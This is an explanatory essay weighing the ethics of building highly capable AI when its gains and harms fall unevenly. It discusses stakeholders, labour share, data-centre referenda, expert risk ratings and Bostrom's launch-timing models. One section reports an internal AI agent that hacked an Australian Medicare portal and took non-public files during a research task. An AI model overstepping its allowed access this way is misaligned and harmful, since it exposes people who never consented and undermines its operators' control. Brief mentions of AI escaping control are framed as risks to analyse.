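# Whether building highly capable AI is justified when its benefits and harms are distributed unevenly

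## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Highly capable AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, and the term also covers the systems that companies are now building towards that level. Much of the literature calls roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters hope for cures, longer lives and fast economic growth. Critics fear lost livelihoods, war, rule by a handful of people and, at the extreme, the death of everyone. It would be hard to decide whether this technology is worth building even if everyone stood to gain and lose equally. But a shareholder in a leading company, a cancer patient, a translator and a farmer in a country with no AI industry have very different prospects, and few of them have any say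 in the decision.

The question is already a practical one in late 2026, when AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the current use of coding agents in AI engineering as arguably the early stage of an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The strongest public models come from just three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. The best models that anyone may download and run are Chinese and some months behind.

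### Which act, whose act, and compared with what

People who argue over whether building highly capable AI is justified often have different acts in mind. Training a stronger model means running the computation that produces it. Releasing it means letting customers or the public use it. Racing means trying to reach some level of capability before a rival does. A person can support one of these without supporting the others. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the time until AGI is ready separately from any pause before full deployment, and finds that for many parameter settings it is best to develop quickly and then pause briefly. Someone who accepts that result favours fast training but opposes immediate release.

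Racing has its own dangers. According to Rendall and colleagues, the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology through haste. A state could build powerful AI without racing to do so. An attempt to build it can also be judged even if it fails. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can make superintelligence, but he still objects to the pursuit.

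Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may have no single launch date, only a long series of small advances and deployments. If so, a verdict on "the launch" may never apply to any actual decision, because each step taken alone looks too minor to need a justification.

The question also has to specify who is acting, because employees, companies and states have different choices. Newport reports that several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. An employee who believes this has to ask whether staying makes that outcome more or less likely, and whether resigning would change anything. A company can decide what to train and when to release it, but it cannot bind its competitors. A state can fund, forbid or negotiate. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended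 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Self-interest can also give a state reason to support a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium becomes possible once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy.

Unlike a company, humanity has no body that makes its decisions. Bostrom notes that nobody fully controls the timing of superintelligence and that different actors want different things. So even if humanity would do well to build superintelligence by some date, it doesn't follow that any particular company may build it. The level of risk worth accepting can also differ widely between humanity and a particular actor. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and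 that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. The post calls such estimates very speculative, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because a selfish individual stakes one life that would end within decades anyway, while humanity stakes everybody who might live later.

Whether building seems justified also depends on the baseline, the alternative with which it is compared. Suppose a company can launch a system today with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. If every developer waits five years, safety research lowers the chance to 2 per cent. If the company holds back and a careless rival launches today instead, the chance is 15 per cent. Assume that each launch, if it goes well, brings the same benefits. Compared with the five-year wait, the company's launch triples the risk in return for getting the benefits sooner, and many people would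 call that reckless. Compared with the rival's launch, it cuts the risk by more than half without delaying the benefits, so it begins to look like a public service. Compared with never building the system, the question is whether the benefits are worth a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Much of the dispute is about the baseline, meaning what would happen if the AI were not built, and there are several ways to get it wrong. One mistake is to treat not building as safe. Bostrom, who likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, argues that there is no "risk-free baseline" because about 170,000 people already die every day. The opposite mistake is to treat not building as the end of progress. Without superintelligence, narrower systems, such as those for designing drugs, might still deliver a fair part of the medical benefit with much less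 of the danger. A third mistake is to assume that a rival would launch if the company did not. That claim needs evidence, and the company's own haste may be what makes the rival hurry.

The baseline also differs from person to person. For someone with two years to live, delaying AI by five years is the same as never building it. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure. Choosing one baseline for everyone therefore favors some of these groups over others.

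### The total, the shares and the control

People discussing the benefits of AI tend to conflate whether the total benefit is large enough, whether it is shared fairly, and who is in control.

A project's total value, the distribution of its benefits and harms, and the accountability of whoever approves it are separate issues. A dam, for example, may produce far more value for a country than it costs, but it may also flood a valley whose families never get the electricity, and a minister whom nobody can remove may have ordered it. Compensating the families would make the distribution fairer without reducing the minister's power, while an election might replace the minister but still leave the families with nothing.

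Much of the writing on AI answers only one of these questions but is quoted as if it answered them all. Bostrom's paper is mainly about the total. It examines how the best date varies with age, health and wealth, but excludes from its scope the possibility that citizens of the leading country, or those who take part in a successful launch, will gain more than others. The forum post *The perpetual technological cage* is about the shares. It predicts that all of humanity will carry the risk of superintelligence while the benefits collect in the United States, China or both, and that the winners will stop other countries from following. As a reader pointed out, that last step assumes that a superintelligence would take orders from the state that built it.

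*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) is about control. Konwinski objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make" in a case where it later reversed itself, not that the decision was bad. On that view, a wise decision would have been open to the same objection. Philosophers use the word "domination" for being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A commenter in the forum thread *Optimal timing for superintelligence* raised a similar objection to Bostrom's surgery comparison, because a social planner in the model decides when to operate and the patient's own preferences play no part. Bostrom could fairly answer that the paper recommends no policy, but even an accurate calculation of benefits can't establish who should make the decision.

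### The moral theories in plain words

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are. It holds that normative properties, such as being right or wrong, "depend only on consequences" (*Consequentialism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). For example, a consequentialist would approve of a vaccination campaign that gives a few people a severe reaction but saves many more from the disease, because the outcome is better overall. Consequentialism is a family of theories, and philosophers disagree about which theories belong to it, as a later entry in the same encyclopedia explains. Some of these theories simply add up everyone's welfare. Others give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, so a consequentialist can care about how benefits are distributed.

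When the outcome is uncertain, a consequentialist has to say which outcome counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes engineers who decide not to reinforce a bridge before it carries a very heavy load, although it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The load crosses safely. Few people will believe the engineers decided correctly, yet that follows if only the actual outcome matters. The usual remedy is to judge decisions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Likewise, if an AI company takes a large chance with everybody's lives and nothing goes wrong, the good outcome does not show that the company was entitled to take that chance.

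Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they break a duty or violate a right, even when they lead to a better outcome. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, uses it to deliver food to a shelter and returns it undamaged. The outcome is good, but he has still wronged his neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes deontology as opposed to consequentialism among theories that guide choice. Deontologists have difficulty with risk, because a duty never to expose others to any danger would forbid driving through a town. They therefore need a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, and it is not obvious what in their theory supplies one.

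Duties can also require action. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) examines whether developers of advanced technology owe benefits to people worldwide. It argues that the cost of building advanced AI should be weighed against the gains it could bring around the world, and may be small by comparison. This is a reply to the objection that people have a duty to help others only when helping costs little, and that advanced AI is too expensive to meet that condition.

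Distributive justice is the part of ethics concerned with how benefits and burdens should be shared among people. Suppose a town has money for one clinic. In the prosperous centre it would save slightly more years of life in total, but in the poor district it would serve people who have no doctor. Someone who prefers the poor district cares about how the benefit is shared as well as how large it is. The same issue arises with risks. The Stanford entry on risk compares exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would put the one person at risk. Many people would reject that choice and accept a slightly higher expected number of deaths to spread the risk.

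The last distinction is between judging *ex ante*, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and judging *ex post*, by how people fare in each possible outcome. If two equally sick patients need a medicine and the hospital has only one dose, a doctor might toss a coin to decide who gets it. The patients have equal chances *ex ante*, but *ex post* one recovers and the other dies, whichever way the coin falls. Highly capable AI could similarly give each person a decent prospect of gaining, even if every likely outcome leaves a few people owning nearly everything and many without a livelihood. Someone judging *ex ante* may find that acceptable, while someone judging *ex post* will want to know what happens to the people who lose.

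### Four possible verdicts

A reader may conclude that building highly capable AI is justified as it is now pursued, by the present companies at roughly the present pace. Bostrom's results give this view some support, although his paper often favours a short pause before deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

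Building highly capable AI may be justified only under certain conditions. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Superintelligence Statement, a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Polling cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory cites the uneven benefits as the reason for signing, and might accept some risk if superintelligence were to benefit all of humanity. Neither of the statement's conditions mentions how the gains will be shared, so a signatory concerned about this has to add a condition or trust the public to insist on one.

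A reader may instead think that building highly capable AI is unjustified but would be less harmful if control were decentralised, meaning spread among many people, firms or states so that none can direct the rest. This view is easy to confuse with approval, but it holds only that decentralisation reduces the harm, just as making passengers wear seat belts reduces the likely harm of drunk driving without justifying it.

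The harshest view is that building highly capable AI is unjustified no matter how control over it is arranged. One argument for this view is that if a superintelligence escapes its makers' control, it hardly matters how many makers there were. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) offers another, that general intelligence is itself dangerous because the ability to remake the world exceeds the ability to foresee the results. Klotz argues against building only on the assumption that general intelligence harms a species' long-term survival, and otherwise concludes that the burden of proof lies with the builders. The supporting evidence, that horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria have outlasted more intelligent animals, seems too weak to support the stronger claim about machines.

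A verdict belongs to one combination of act, actor and baseline. Somebody can think training justified on conditions and racing unjustified, without contradiction.

The questions have a natural order, because the later ones depend on answers to the earlier ones. The first is who gains and who is harmed, since the benefits and harms must be identified before they can be totalled or their distribution judged. The next two are whether the total benefit outweighs the total harm and whether the shares are fair. Even if both answers are favourable, it remains open whether anyone may impose the risk on people who have not consented. If the shares are unfair, the next question is whether spreading the gains would correct that. Power over the system needs separate treatment, because even a fair division of the gains may depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the system. The last questions before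 the overall verdict are whether decentralised control would change it and whether the prospect of somebody else building the system excuses building it oneself.

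## Listing who gains and who is harmed

To judge how the benefits and harms of AI are distributed, one first has to list them in a table with a row for each group of people, such as the shareholders of AI companies or the residents of a town with a data centre. Each row has five entries: the benefit, the harm, how likely each is, whether anyone could compensate for the harm, and whether the people in the group chose to be exposed to it.

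Benefits and harms are differences from the baseline. If a translator earned £40,000 last year and earns £30,000 this year, AI has cost her £10,000 only if she would otherwise have kept her old income, and perhaps her biggest client was going bankrupt anyway. The probabilities matter because the account includes both things that have happened and things that people hope for or fear. An electricity bill that has already gone up counts in full, while a cure that may exist in 2035 counts for less. The cure's probability is better given as a range, since nobody can justify a single figure.

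Even when a harm can be compensated, the people harmed may never be paid. Money can fully make up for a higher electricity bill and partly make up for a lost career, but it can't compensate someone who has died.

The entry for choice is the hardest to fill in, because people often agree to one thing and get another. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could later produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice. The actor can't easily withdraw, because removing the recordings' influence would mean retraining the model. The paper is about personal data, but the same problem arises elsewhere. An office worker who agrees to try an AI tool, for example, hasn't agreed to be replaced by it. A "yes" in this column should therefore come with a note of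 exactly what the person agreed to.

One person can also appear in several rows, because each row describes a role. A nurse may use a chatbot, hold shares in chip companies through a pension fund and live next to a data centre. Whether a person gains or loses overall depends on the combined effects of all their roles.

### Gains to users, patients and owners

The best-documented gain is that AI has become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

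How much users gain from falling prices depends on what they buy. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, which is fast but far less than 13-fold. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) before they answer. The two sets of results are compatible because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the market more broadly. Someone who wants an answer that would have been impressive in early 2025 can now get it for almost nothing, but a firm that gives long jobs to the newest reasoning models may save nothing per job.

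Zhu also found that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, although it barely changed the ranking of the models. That is a large change for an index that falls by 0.73, so any precise figure for the gain to users is somewhat doubtful. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argued that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices is a subsidy from investors. If so, some of the users' gain should be listed as a cost to investors, and that gain may not last. Low prices also harm people who sell the same service by hand, so the list needs separate rows for the client who pays less for a translation and the translator who loses the fee.

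Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But a count of users doesn't measure benefit, because some users save hours of dull work and others use AI because their employer insists on it.

The share of a country's jobs that AI will affect does not show whether the country will gain or be harmed. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries, 40 per cent in emerging economies and 26 per cent in the poorest countries. Its economists compared the tasks in each occupation with what AI can do, then counted the people in occupations where the two overlapped. The figures include jobs that AI would make more productive as well as jobs that it would replace, so the low figure for poor countries partly means that they have less to gain. The United Nations Development Programme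 warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. Foreign ownership of AI models makes this more likely, because a country that buys access to them gets cheaper services while the profits and most of the tax on those profits go abroad.

Some scientific gains have already arrived. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists anywhere can look up its predictions for free. Stewart also notes AI's growing role in mathematical publications. But before a predicted protein shape helps a patient, somebody has to develop a drug, test it, get it approved and sell it at a price that the patient or a health service can afford. AI may also bring much longer lives, as some people expect, but the account should list this as a forecast, with a date, a probability and a note on who will have access. For example,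 a cancer drug expected to reach rich countries in 2032 and poor ones in 2045 would need a separate row for each group.

The owners and staff of AI companies have done very well. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic took in roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million as of May 2026, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the largest public companies. But their costs are also enormous. Epoch AI puts the up-front price of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and the companies could still lose money for years. Investors chose that risk, though, and can sell their shares, while people who live near a data centre have no comparable way out.

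### Jobs and labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, with the rest going mainly to owners of capital. If AI lets companies replace workers with machines, labour's share should fall, and in the United States it has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, reports the lowest figure on record. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Because the measures differ, the two percentages don't show a three-point drop in three months.

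Most of this decline should not be listed as a harm from AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, traces the figure for businesses outside farming back to 1947. It peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least two thirds of the fall from the peak came before chatbots were available. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the decline to 2001. Recent productivity growth is poor evidence of a benefit from AI for the same reason. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the surprising gains so far predate AI.

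This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from AI. A trend that began in 2001 may have several causes, and AI may be a recent one. The national share can't isolate AI's contribution, even if it falls further. To do that, economists would have to compare similar workers who differ in how much of their work AI can do, and check whether their pay or employment diverged after the tools arrived.

Workers can become richer even as their share of national income falls. Suppose that national income grows from 100 to 110 while labour's share drops from 55 to 53 per cent. Workers' income rises from 55 to 58.3, although owners gain more. Whether this counts as a harm depends on one's view of fairness, and the account should record both the amount and the share so that people with different views can use it.

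The evidence on jobs is less dramatic than many headlines suggest. *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (Barr, February 2026) described an American labour market that had slowed through the previous summer and was stabilising. In a July speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Barr treated AI's effect on inequality as an open question. AI might give more people access to valuable skills, or it might strengthen the advantages of a group that is already ahead. Barr listed worker displacement first among the ways AI could widen inequality. For now, mass job loss counts as a possible harm, with a wide range of probabilities. But a copywriter whose client has switched to a chatbot has suffered an actual loss, even if national employment is steady.

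### Data workers and the neighbours of data centres

AI companies also depend on people, many of them in poorer countries, who label and check the material that models learn from. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Some described lasting distress. These workers accepted the job, and it may have paid better than their alternatives. It is therefore fair to list the harm as chosen, but that choice counts for less if they didn't know what they would be reading or had few other ways to earn a living. The harm was also cheaper to reduce than most others in the account, through higher pay, shorter shifts and proper counselling.

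In November 2026, people who live beside data centres had an unusual chance to vote on them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures on restricting data centres in 10 American states. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted against letting the city council approve data centres for AI. In Chouteau Township, also in Illinois, 83 per cent were against, as were at least 74 per cent in three other townships.

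*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and who decides what is built in their town. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports concern about pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought data centre projects for years before the issue became national.

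These votes are excellent evidence for the column on choice, since they show that most voters in these places don't want the buildings. But they don't measure how much anyone's bill went up, so they are rather poor evidence for the column on harm. They also come from towns where somebody cared enough to get the question onto the ballot, so voters elsewhere may feel differently. Some votes, such as Joliet's, are only advisory.

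To measure the harm to a data centre's neighbours, one would record electricity bills, air quality, noise and the level of the water table before it opens and again afterwards, and compare the changes with those in a similar town that has no data centre. Tax revenue and jobs should be counted too, though construction jobs end and the tax may go to a county whose other residents live too far away to hear the noise. Most of these harms could be compensated, for example by making the operator pay for new power lines, so part of the neighbours' complaint is that nobody has offered them compensation.

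Some of AI's harms, such as its emissions, spread widely. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites Google's own figures, which put the company's emissions 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite better efficiency and more renewable power. Not all of that increase comes from AI. The paper concludes that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few rich organisations collect the benefits. This is plausible, but the paper is a selective literature review illustrated with six interviews, so it can support a claim about the direction of the inequality but not about its size.

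### People harmed by systems they never used

People who avoid AI products can still be exposed to them. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out the agent's instructions. Both this article and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) report that the agent took public and non-public files.

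OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It first tried to tell someone in Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in, by emailing the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the message about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew.

The harm seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". It would be false to list the theft of millions of patients' data as a harm, but Australian taxpayers did pay for an investigation, a taskforce and a review.

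The case is more useful for filling in the other columns. The people whose health scheme was involved had not agreed to the agent's work and did not benefit from it. Refusing to use ChatGPT would not have protected them. They could not have claimed compensation for any harm until someone told them about it. If the files had contained patient records, those twelve weeks would have mattered a great deal. Misuse of models that anyone can download creates the same kind of victims, but there may be no company to notify anyone.

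### What 272 specialists expected

For harms that haven't happened yet, the account has to rely on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries rated 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

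For every risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

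One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Without new measures, the experts gave it an average severity of 3.47, close to the highest score of 3.49, and an 18 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, with a confidence interval from about 12 to 25 per cent. With new measures, they put that chance at 11 per cent, the same as for the separate risk of inequality and unemployment. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

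The experts also rated each group's vulnerability and responsibility, again from 1 to 5. Users of AI and "affected stakeholders", people such as consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions but may not use AI themselves, scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. The order was nearly reversed for responsibility, with developers of general-purpose AI and governments scoring 4 or 5 and affected stakeholders 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. They acknowledge that aviation and medicine have the same pattern, since passengers, for example, can't inspect the engine. But aviation has binding standards and liability rules, which are new or missing for AI.

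Saeri and colleagues write that their numbers, including the 18 per cent figure, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, which weakens the survey as evidence about how gains are distributed across the world.

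The category also combines the concentration of power with the unfair sharing of benefits, and an expert who feared only one of them had no way to show which. The scale is poorly suited to measuring unfair sharing. If AI moves $200 billion a year from workers to shareholders, it is unclear whether that counts as a loss of $200 billion or of nothing. An expert might be nearly certain that the benefits will be shared unfairly and still put a low probability on catastrophe, so the 18 per cent is not the probability of unfair sharing. The study also did not ask about benefits, so it can help only with the harms.

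### A provisional account

Based on this evidence, the main rows are roughly as follows. The last two columns are judgements, and readers may want to change some of them.

| Group | Main benefit | Main harm | How certain | Could money compensate? | Did they choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff of AI companies | Pay, profits and the value of shares | Financial loss if the boom ends | High revenue already; future profits uncertain | Yes | Yes |
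| Users | Cheaper and better services | Errors and dependence | Lower prices already; value varies by task | Mostly | Partly |
| Patients | New treatments | Death or illness if treatments come late | Forecast | No, for deaths | No |
| Workers whose jobs AI can do | Higher productivity for some | Lost work or lower pay | Some individual losses already; national effect unclear | Partly | Rarely |
| Data workers in poorer countries | Wages | Low pay and distress | Reported cases | Partly | Yes, with few alternatives |
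| Neighbours of data centres | Tax revenue and some jobs | Bills, noise and pollution | Opposition certain; size of harm varies by site | Mostly | Often voted against it |
| People who never use AI | Indirect, such as cheaper goods | Breaches and other accidents | Isolated cases so far | Only if they find out | No |

A row for the whole of humanity would have to include the chance that everyone dies, on which estimates differ enormously.

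Even a careful table hides differences between people, because every row is an average. If nine workers each lose £1,000 a year and one gains £19,000, the ten are £1,000 better off on average. Splitting each group until its members fare more or less alike would fix this. Failing that, the table can at least record how many people lose and how much the worst-off lose. The row "Workers whose jobs AI can do" is too broad, because it contains both senior programmers who now do the work of five people and graduates whom nobody hires.

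The people harmed by delay are easy to leave out because nobody can name them. A dismissed translator can tell an interviewer what happened, but nobody, including the patient, knows who will die in 2031 for want of a drug that faster research would have produced. Bostrom's surgery comparison helps correct this omission, but this row should include only people whom highly capable AI would have saved and ordinary medicine or narrower AI would not. If the account lists their lives as a benefit of building AI, it can't also list their deaths as a harm of not building it, because that would count them twice.

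### An invented example with 100 people

Real accounts of who gains and who is harmed have too many gaps to show clearly where moral theories disagree, so a simple example with invented numbers helps. In this example, each of 100 people has a single score for how well their life goes, with 0 for death. A project to build highly capable AI has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise succeeds.

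| Group | Number of people | Score if nobody builds | Score if the project succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff | 10 | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| The middle | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| The worst-off | 30 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

In the baseline, nobody builds the system and everyone keeps their present score. The scores for success show what people get before anyone shares the gains with them. The worst-off lose even if the system succeeds, perhaps because they lose work to cheaper AI and own no part of what replaces them. The 15 per cent is illustrative, not an estimate of the real risk.

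## Comparing total benefit with total harm

A consequentialist adds up the expected benefits and harms of building highly capable AI and compares the total with the expected value of the baseline. The result depends heavily on what is counted, though the arithmetic is easy. Some authors count extra years of life, others count extra wealth, and others count people who haven't been born yet. Their estimates of the extinction risk at which building would be no better or worse than the baseline range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

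### Longer lives against the risk of extinction

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery may kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it would bring many more years in better health. A sensible patient would ask how likely they are to die in surgery, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon might be available next year. Bostrom puts numbers on the same questions for superintelligence, counting only people who are alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, because it counts only effects on particular people.

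The simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent. Somebody whose risk never rose above that would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

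(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. People who die at a constant rate of m a year live for 1/m years on average. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

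x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The threshold is again 97 per cent if the death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400 and quality of life does not change. It rises to 98.6 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good.

Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years of life. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if those 60 years are also twice as good. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing in time for people now alive therefore has reason to disregard the 97 per cent figure.

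The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, but dropping that assumption changes the threshold less than one might expect. If only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and the other nine keep their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years. Launching then still raises the average at any risk below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing.

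Bostrom wrote in reply to a critic that presenting 97 per cent as an acceptable risk could be highly misleading, because the model shows only when life expectancy rises and ignores much else, including distribution. The critic had cited a footnote saying that x, the probability of extinction, could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and the gamble with extinction looks even worse to anyone who cares about later generations, since the mass killing would leave survivors. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. That is plausible, but a comparison of total benefit and harm doesn't capture that difference.

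### When to launch

In practice, developers could also wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom's next model supposes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls, a launch at time t gives an expected number of life-years equal to

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

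The part before the plus sign is the years people live before the launch. The part after it is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), or immediately if the risk is already lower than that.

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under this formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cancel the gain. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, the wait is 9.4 years. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, it's worth waiting until the risk is about 3 per cent, which takes only 3.9 years. When progress is very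 slow, launching at once is often better because waiting reduces the risk so little. The longest waits tend to come when the risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

Bostrom then changes how the model values the years gained. Discounting makes a year of life count for less the later it comes. This usually lengthens the wait, because the centuries after a successful launch lose much of their value while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Risk aversion makes each extra year count for less the more years a person already has, which generally favours more caution. Most people are risk-averse in this sense and would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. The table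 gives some of the best waiting times, with each row after the first adding to the row above.

| What the model includes | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| A 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after success | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
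| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The best wait in the last column ranges from zero to 29 years, though a reasonable person might hold the values in any row. The 4.4-year wait would also end in a launch with a 48 per cent chance of killing everyone. The table therefore gives little support for choosing a precise date.

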